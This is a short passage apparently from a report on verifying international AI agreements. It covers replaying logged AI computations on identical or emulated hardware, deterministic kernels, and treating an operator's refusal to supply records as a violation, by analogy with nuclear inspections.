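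To handle variation in floating-point results, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the operator log its batches, kernel versions, seeds and how it split the model across GPUs. The inspector can then replay the work either on identical hardware, with network taps to control what that hardware sends out, or on software that imitates the hardware. They also cite DeepSeek, which in 2026 released kernels that give repeatable results for a large mixture-of-experts model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

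If the exact rerun still disagrees, or the operator refuses to supply a record, the dispute moves beyond technical checks. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, refusing to cooperate counts as a sign of a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.
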